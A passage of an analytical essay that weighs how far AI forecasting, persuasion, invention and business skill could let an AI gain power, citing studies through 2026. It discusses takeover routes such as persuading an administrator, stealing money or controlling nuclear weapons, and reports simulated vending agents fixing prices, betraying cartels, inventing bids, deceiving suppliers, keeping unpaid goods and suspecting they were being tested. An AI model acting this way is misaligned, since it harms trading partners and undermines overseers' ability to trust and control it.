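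A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens that suspicion. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted the model for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Since either adjustment works, its success doesn't show whether the original error was in the starting conditions or the model. They now doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result, because some of the improvement may be overfitting, which means matching the accidents of one known outcome.

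AI models may also be less chaotic than the real atmosphere, in which the smallest errors grow fastest. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such rapid growth in AI weather models and traced its absence to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They also compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but with one-hour steps small errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that small errors may matter little to large weather systems even in the real atmosphere, and neither study settles the question.

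The two-week limit on real forecasts is therefore in doubt, but no forecast has broken it yet. AI has overcome another supposed limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records. Today's AI models train on about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

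A limit on what AI can predict can be very wrong if it was calculated for a worse method than the AI uses. A limit that follows from how fast errors grow is more robust, because it applies to every method of prediction.

Some less detailed forecasts are possible beyond two weeks. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. In weeks five and six, it did better than a leading physics-based system on several measures. A farmer might learn that next month will probably be dry, but not whether it will rain on the 14th. Forecasts of political events may have a similar limit, but that would need to be tested separately.

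### Can an AI improve its predictions by improving itself?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI could make itself smarter, use the extra intelligence to improve itself further, and end up controlling the world. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises with intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that if difficulty also rises with intelligence, growth can settle to a steady pace.

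He then asks how a system could get better at prediction, which almost every plan needs. In Bayes' rule he finds four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than the exact answer.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with better beliefs, but without evidence it has no way to tell which beliefs are better.
- It can get more or better data, which it can't do without contact with the world.

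Benthall concludes that a system won't get very far by rewriting its own program, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

His argument is right about a system that only modifies itself. But the limits on accuracy and speed could be a long way off. He also lists the difficulty of getting data as "Unknown". Whether an AI's predictions would soon stop improving depends largely on that difficulty, so he dismisses the danger too confidently. For an AI connected to the internet, data may be easy to get for some purposes and almost impossible to get for others.

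### Getting more out of the same data

An AI could start by reading everything already on record. No scientist has time to read more than a small fraction of the published literature, and a result in one field sometimes answers a question in another. An AI that could connect such findings might avoid delays like the one over CRISPR, and old data would be nearly as useful to it as new data.

Simulations are another source of data. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI weather model that generated more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, which the researchers used to train a second model. After they adapted the second model to real conditions, its long-range forecasts were about as good as a leading forecasting centre's, and it improved with more artificial data. In controlled tests, though, it nearly matched but didn't surpass the model that had produced the data. A simulation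 works out the consequences of what its builders put into it, so it can't supply a fact they left out.

Simulations can also drift away from reality. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine leading AI weather models for a simulated year. The failures included weather that became unstable, drifted or lost its seasons.

Choosing experiments well may reduce the number of tests the most. Suppose an engineer has a million candidate materials and only one works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. If each test can rule out half of the remaining candidates, 20 tests are enough. But if each test takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, they take 20 weeks however fast the AI thinks.

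### New weapons and machines by thought alone

Yudkowsky's story ends with an invention of this kind. The aliens who sent the pictures turn out to be slow and rather stupid, and the humans are living inside a simulation on the aliens' computer. The humans get access to the aliens' internet, design tiny machines and trick an alien into mixing the ingredients. They can act freely in the aliens' world within three alien days of first contact, which is half a billion years for the humans.

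Even this plan relies on more than thought. The humans read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. They use the aliens' laboratories to make the parts. They do skip testing, because their designs come out of simulations and apparently work the first time.

A real design's chance of working at the first attempt depends on how reliable its untested assumptions are. Suppose a new machine depends on 1,000 independent assumptions of this kind and fails if any one is wrong. If each is 99% likely to be right, the machine has a 0.004% chance of working at the first attempt. At 99.9% the chance is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. A system that understood the physics much better than people do could therefore need only a few prototypes where people would need thousands.

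The improvement would be greatest where engineers already have reliable equations and good measurements, as they do for bridges. It would be smaller for anything that depends on how a living organism responds or how a new material ages, because existing data may not contain the answer. This includes biological weapons, which also take tacit knowledge to make. If an AI had to run tests, it would need a laboratory, materials, and people or robots to do the work, so it would again face the constraints that the new technology was supposed to remove.

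That makes it unlikely that an AI could think up a radically new weapon and have it work without any tests. But an AI with a destructive goal might not need a new weapon. Governments already have thousands of nuclear warheads and have tested the designs, so they know the weapons work. An AI that gained control of them would not need to run any experiments.

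## Forecasting and persuasion: two limits predicted in 2025 and tested since

An AI that wanted to control nuclear warheads would have to get past the people who guard them. That would be easier if it could predict what they would do or persuade them to help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, and stated their doubts as two testable predictions.

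### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to change a great deal. Developers can improve a model quickly, but companies have to turn it into products and customers have to change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained workers. Early AI use also looked limited. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

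Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's surroundings). Like Grace, they think people owe most of their power to accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent disaster by stopping capable systems from gaining much power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that this can work, so they concentrate on giving AI harmless goals.

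If AI is a tool, the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist in late 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022, who could also use an image generator. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that chess is an exception, since a person with an engine can do little better than copy its moves, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that.

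In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to some misreadings in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" was never meant to imply that adapting to AI would be trivial, and that institutions should prepare to react to effects nobody can foresee.

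Slow adoption would give some protection against an AI with a destructive goal by delaying the point at which people have put AIs in charge of much of the economy. It would do less to stop an AI that breaks into computers, since breaking in doesn't depend on people choosing to use the AI.

### Two predictions about headroom

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident of this when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

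Both predictions assume there is little room to improve on the best human performance. Chaos is one possible reason. Grace adds that people may already have most of the available value, as with forks, which she guesses are 95% as good as they could be. She expects more room for improvement where thinking speed is the bottleneck or where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic.

For forecasting, a little algebra makes the idea exact. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a chance q of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand, a forecaster who gives it a probability p can expect a score of

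q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Nobody can remove the first term, so forecasters can improve only by reducing the second. For an event with a 30% chance, a perfect forecaster has an average score of 0.21. Someone who says 40% does only slightly worse, with an average of 0.22.

But nobody knows q. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, were scoring about 0.081 on one set of questions in October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That score would be almost perfect if every event had a 9% or 91% chance of happening and no research could make the outcome more certain, but far from perfect if better research could have settled most of the questions in advance. The only practical way to find out is to see whether anyone scores better.

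### AI against the best forecasters

The superforecasters' score comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are about how published data series, such as share prices, will move. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

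"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. The human forecasts were also two years old. The institute had last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, and it estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is good. Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out teams as harder to beat.

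Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well on market questions by repeating the market's price. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants, human and AI, with the prices they had received. After a correction for the number of tests, none reliably beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. An AI system may therefore be able to match superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than copying the price.

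AI systems then came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Humans came third and fourth. The competition ran for four months in the summer of 2026, and its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

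The humans in the cup weren't necessarily the world's best, and they competed as individuals. The scoring also rewarded whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news all day. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, Preseen, calls recent tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. He says Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, which is more research than most people would do for a share of a $5,000 prize.

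Metaculus runs a closer match to the prediction. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
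| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Many of the professionals also use language models for research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

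*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique of the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. As worded, the forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has matched a team of trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. Most of the questions in that comparison also weren't about geopolitics.

The prediction is less secure than it was, though. The bots were far behind when Narayanan and Kapoor made it, but were no longer far behind a year later. If people are already near the limit, the bots should now stop gaining on them. If there is a lot of room for improvement, the bots should pull ahead within a few seasons. Results from the two most recent seasons don't show which is true.

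Human forecasters provide some evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. Good Judgment compared its own superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. One race was still undecided, but neither result would change which had the better score. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, however, because an error in the national polls would affect all of them.

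The prediction could also hold trivially if professionals can consult the best bot, because they could copy its answers and never fall far behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of "simple" tools, which presumably excludes a bot that forecasts as well as its user. A fair test would need rules on which tools the humans may use.

### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of persuasion. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.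 A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them returned for the second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching brought no statistically significant improvement.

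The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. It mattered little whether the claims were true, and participants hardly noticed false ones. This fits Grace's guess that headroom is large where speed is the bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that the AI argued better, word for word, than a good debater. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so the humans couldn't use prepared text or an AI's help. A debater who pasted in the AI's replies would presumably have been as persuasive as the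 AI.

Changing an opinion about policy doesn't require participants to give anything up, so these results don't bear directly on a prediction about self-interest. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

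The AI persuaded people to act against their interests only in the narrow sense that donating left them poorer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed this kind of case. Discussing an earlier study that tested whether AI could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, they pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. A pound is a much smaller sacrifice, and a donor who cares about children may be doing what she wants with it. The result is impressive, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Refuting it would require an experiment in which AI persuades people to do themselves serious harm, which an ethics committee is unlikely to approve.

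The words "against their own self-interest" also make the prediction less reassuring than it sounds. The victim of a con thinks she is making a good investment. The Tlaxcalans who joined Cortés thought the alliance served them, and for a while it did. An employee who gives an AI a password to repair a supposed fault doesn't believe she is harming herself. An AI could gain a lot of power with the help of people who thought they were doing something sensible, so the participants' failure to notice false claims is more worrying than the donations.

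### What a better persuader could gain

Mass persuasion has to overcome forgetting and inattention. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

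The participants were also paid to take part. If one adult in ten would have such a conversation unpaid, average opinion across the country would move by 1.3 points at first, with 0.2 points remaining some months later. That could decide a close vote held the next day, but it is far from controlling a population. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that here.

People who oppose an AI-assisted persuader can use AI too. Grace imagines much better advertising soon meeting much better resistance to it, and brilliant virtual prosecutors facing brilliant virtual defence lawyers, leaving things roughly where they started. Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides rely on the same few models, the advantage may go to whoever decides what those models will argue for. Shared models weaken this protection if the persuader is itself an AI with a destructive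 goal, because someone who checks its claims with another copy of the same model may get the same falsehoods back.

An AI might not need to persuade many people. One administrator with the right access could be enough, and AI agents have already pressed a real person to accept code. Here a refusal does the AI little harm, but a report to the authorities could end the plan. If the AI approaches people one at a time, and each has a chance s of agreeing and a chance r of reporting it, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

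s/(s + r).

With s at 1% and r at 10%, that is about 9%. An AI three times as persuasive would raise it to 23%. If a company then doubled r by training its staff to report suspicious requests, it would fall to 13%. In this case, ordinary precautions can offset much of the advantage of superior persuasion.

### What a better forecaster could gain

To bring down a government or choose its successor, an AI would need to know what would happen if it did one thing rather than another, not just that the government will probably fall. AI seems to be weaker at such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them in about 2025, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told the blog's author in late 2026 that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

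Good forecasts are also becoming cheap for everyone. A prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest to buy such services, and the British government has been a customer of another start-up, Mantic. People defending themselves against an AI could therefore have forecasts nearly as good as its own, unless it stayed far ahead of the systems on sale.

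The clearest reward for better forecasts is money, which would ease an economic constraint. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander treats trading profits as the sign that AI has overtaken human forecasters. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that is one of the best returns in the market's history, and people hear less about the bots that lost money.

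Profits like that shrink as more traders use the same methods. If a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents and an AI correctly puts the chance of a payout at 55%, it can expect to gain 10% on each bet, but only about 2% once rival systems have pushed the price up to 54 cents. A trader also needs an account, starting money and a way to spend the winnings. In the Kalshi case, a person supplied the account and the $35.

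## AI agents that run shops, and the paperclip maker that has to pay

An agent with enough money can buy materials, machines and labour from strangers without having to overpower them. This matters for the best-known story of AI catastrophe, in which Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns the whole world into paperclips and paperclip factories, and people die because they are in the way.

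Milton Mueller, who works on public policy at Georgia Tech, raises economic objections to this story in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He argues that each extra paperclip is worth less than the one before, that wire and other inputs get more expensive as the AI buys more of them, and that the AI needs money to pay for them.

### Would it ever have enough paperclips?

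Whether each extra paperclip is worth less than the last depends on the goal, and the assumption fits a paperclip company better than Bostrom's AI. A company sells its clips, and customers who already have plenty won't pay much for more. Bostrom's AI wants paperclips for their own sake, so the billionth can be worth as much to it as the first.

The falling value of each extra paperclip wouldn't make the AI stop, either. People stop buying paperclips because they would rather spend the money on something else, such as lunch. An AI that wants only paperclips has nothing else to buy, so it would spend its last dollar on them even if another one was worth almost nothing.

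An AI that values each extra paperclip less than the last would be more cautious about risk. Suppose the AI can safely make a million paperclips, or attempt a takeover that leads to a trillion if it succeeds and leaves it with one if it fails. If value is proportional to the number of paperclips, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a million. If value rises with the square root of the number, the chance has to exceed 0.1%, and if it rises with the logarithm, 50%. A developer who could make the value of extra paperclips fall sharply would get a much more cautious AI, but nobody can assume that every AI will be built this way.

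Rising prices are a stronger objection because they affect any buyer, whatever it wants. Suppose the price of wire starts at $1 a unit and rises steadily, reaching $2 at the millionth unit. Buying q million units then costs q + q²/2 million dollars. One million units cost $1.5 million, but $15 million buys only about 4.6 million units, and $1.5 billion buys about 54 million. A buyer with a thousand times as much money therefore gets only about 54 times as much wire.

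High prices eventually encourage other people to open mines and factories, which may bring prices back down. But even if steel stayed at $600 a tonne, the AI would need over a trillion dollars to buy the nearly two billion tonnes the world makes in a year.

### Taking instead of buying

The usual answer is that a superintelligence would take what it wanted instead of paying, so prices wouldn't limit it. Mueller replies that taking things requires physical power, because someone or something has to go to the steelworks and take the steel away.

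He is right about steel, but a thief can take money or computing power remotely. Rising prices still limit what stolen money can buy. In the example above, ten times the budget buys less than five times the wire.

A thief also loses a supplier. A steelworks that gets paid will use its own engineers and tacit knowledge to make more steel next month. If it is robbed, it will stop supplying the thief, who must then keep finding new victims or take over the works and find workers or machines to run it. For an AI without an army of robots, honest trade may be the better way to get materials for quite a long time. How much it could get would depend on how much it could earn.

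### A fridge in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, began to study whether an AI agent could run a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying.

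Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and chatted with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When staff started ordering metal cubes as a joke, it bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

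Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It lacked a reliable memory and some resistance to customers, so more capital would only have let it lose more money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to say yes.

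The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that by the end the shop rarely had a loss-making week, and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Claudius, the agent running the shop, now used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could also see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and suppliers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.

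Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was forcing Claudius to follow a procedure that required it to look up the price and delivery date before quoting either. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and customers had also begun to tire of haggling, so the results don't show how much each of these contributed.

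A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Some nights the two agents drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks they shared blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A third agent, whose separate job was to design T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful.

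Staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas. Claudius and Cash were about to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

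The sums were also small. Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the summer of 2025, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at a little over $14,000 before costs.

### A simulated year with $500

Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is its final account balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices, and it has to deal with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

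The table gives average balances from five or six runs per model. Futurism reported the two lowest balances in February 2026, and the others were current in late September.

| Model | Developer | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
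| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Just over $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Just under $5,500 |

The best score nearly doubled in about seven months, but there is still a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That figure is a calculation rather than the result of a person playing the game, so it is a rough guide to how far the models trail people.

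Astra multiplied its money by 31. If a business could do that every year, $500 would grow to over a trillion dollars within seven years. No business can, because only so many people who pass a vending machine want a drink. To keep growing, a seller has to find new locations, products and customers, and these are often harder to find than the first ones.

Newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. It earned more when Andon Labs told it to think less. Andon Labs guesses that long deliberation filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and forgot more.

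Another problem is that models recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It remembered details from the benchmark's research paper. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it suspected that the examiners had arranged it. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. A model this suspicious might do better with real customers, or it might be just as suspicious of them.

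### Shops in the open market

Andon Labs has also put an AI in charge of a shop open to the public, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The manager, Luna, is an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to make a profit.

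Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It was less good at running the shop day to day. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article in Spider's Web that draws on *The New York Times*, says that Luna kept ordering candles and that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale.

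KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. A visiting reporter quoted by Slashdot said that after five months the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

Bloomberg reported that Luna had calculated the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even. If that figure means sales, it looks too low. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, and a clerk on $23 an hour costs $184 for eight hours. That leaves $66 a day for the stock, the AI and everything else.

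Many shops with human managers lose money in their first year too, and nobody ran a second Andon Market with a human manager for comparison. Luna also runs on a weaker model than the top models in the table. Its trouble with staff is more informative, because a vending machine simulation has no staff. One clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back of the shop because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He described himself as almost "running the store", alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

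Another employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The result is mixed for an AI trying to act through hired people, because Luna hired them easily but managed them badly and needed a human company to be their legal employer.

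Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AIs think up businesses and run them in the real world. The ideas include same-day funeral programmes and a Santa-themed website. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Some may have only just opened, but each had to find customers starting from none, which the simulated vending machine doesn't require.

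Sales were somewhat better at another Andon Labs business, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news. The AI manager there, Mona, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (very roughly $5,000) before costs.

### Cartels, lies and unpaid goods

In the simulations, some models made money in ways that would get a real shopkeeper into trouble. These simulations are the closest thing to a test of whether an AI would take what it wants instead of buying it. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

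In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch summary that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes.

The betrayal makes arithmetic sense. At $2.15 each bottle makes 65 cents in profit, so three sellers who share the customers equally get about 22 cents per customer. Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so a seller at $2.14 makes 64 cents from almost every customer until the others react. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's total in this contest as $11,182, but that was its average when it played alone.) Opus 5 behaved badly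 too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented rival bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examines motives more closely. In separate business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered doing it under the name of market stabilisation. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

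Three newer models deceived their suppliers instead of forming cartels, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of keeping quiet when a supplier sent the same order twice. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and it won three of its four Arena games.

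The winners didn't necessarily get rich by breaking the rules. Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in its Arena games, and it came last, behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, at least partly because it fell for scams and let its machine run empty, mistakes that an honest agent could avoid.

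The simulations are better evidence that models are willing to cheat than that they would cheat real people. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In the real shops, the agents were too generous and lenient instead. They gave away stock and tolerated a clerk who rarely arrived on time. But those agents ran on older or weaker models, so the difference could be due to the models rather than to the real customers.

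The reasons models gave for behaving well are less reassuring. Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, seemingly to avoid punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended on how easy an offence was to detect, since lies in a negotiation are harder to prove than insurance fraud. If so, such a model would cheat more as it got better at hiding things.

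Still, all of this cheating depended on other traders' trust. GPT-6 Sol could keep unpaid goods only because it received them before paying. A supplier less clever than the model can prevent that by demanding payment in advance, and many suppliers would soon do so with an AI known for not paying.

### What a real business would add

The same models finished with 12% to 37% less money in the Arena, where they faced only two rivals, than when they played Vending-Bench 2 alone. An AI entering a real market would compete with established firms that have known brands and loyal customers, and many of those firms would also use AI.

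Law is mostly missing too. In some simulations a model can report a competitor for unfair behaviour, but no court can fine a model, freeze its account or order it to return goods. Real cartels, by contrast, often collapse because one member confesses in return for a lighter punishment. The AI shopkeepers also needed people to tell them about laws on onions and minimum wages.

The lack of credit probably makes the models look worse than they are. A model that starts with $500 can expand only as fast as it earns, while a promising real business can borrow. Luna applied for credit, but lenders want a borrower they can sue, and for now that means a person or a company. An AI could borrow through its owner, who would be responsible for the debt.

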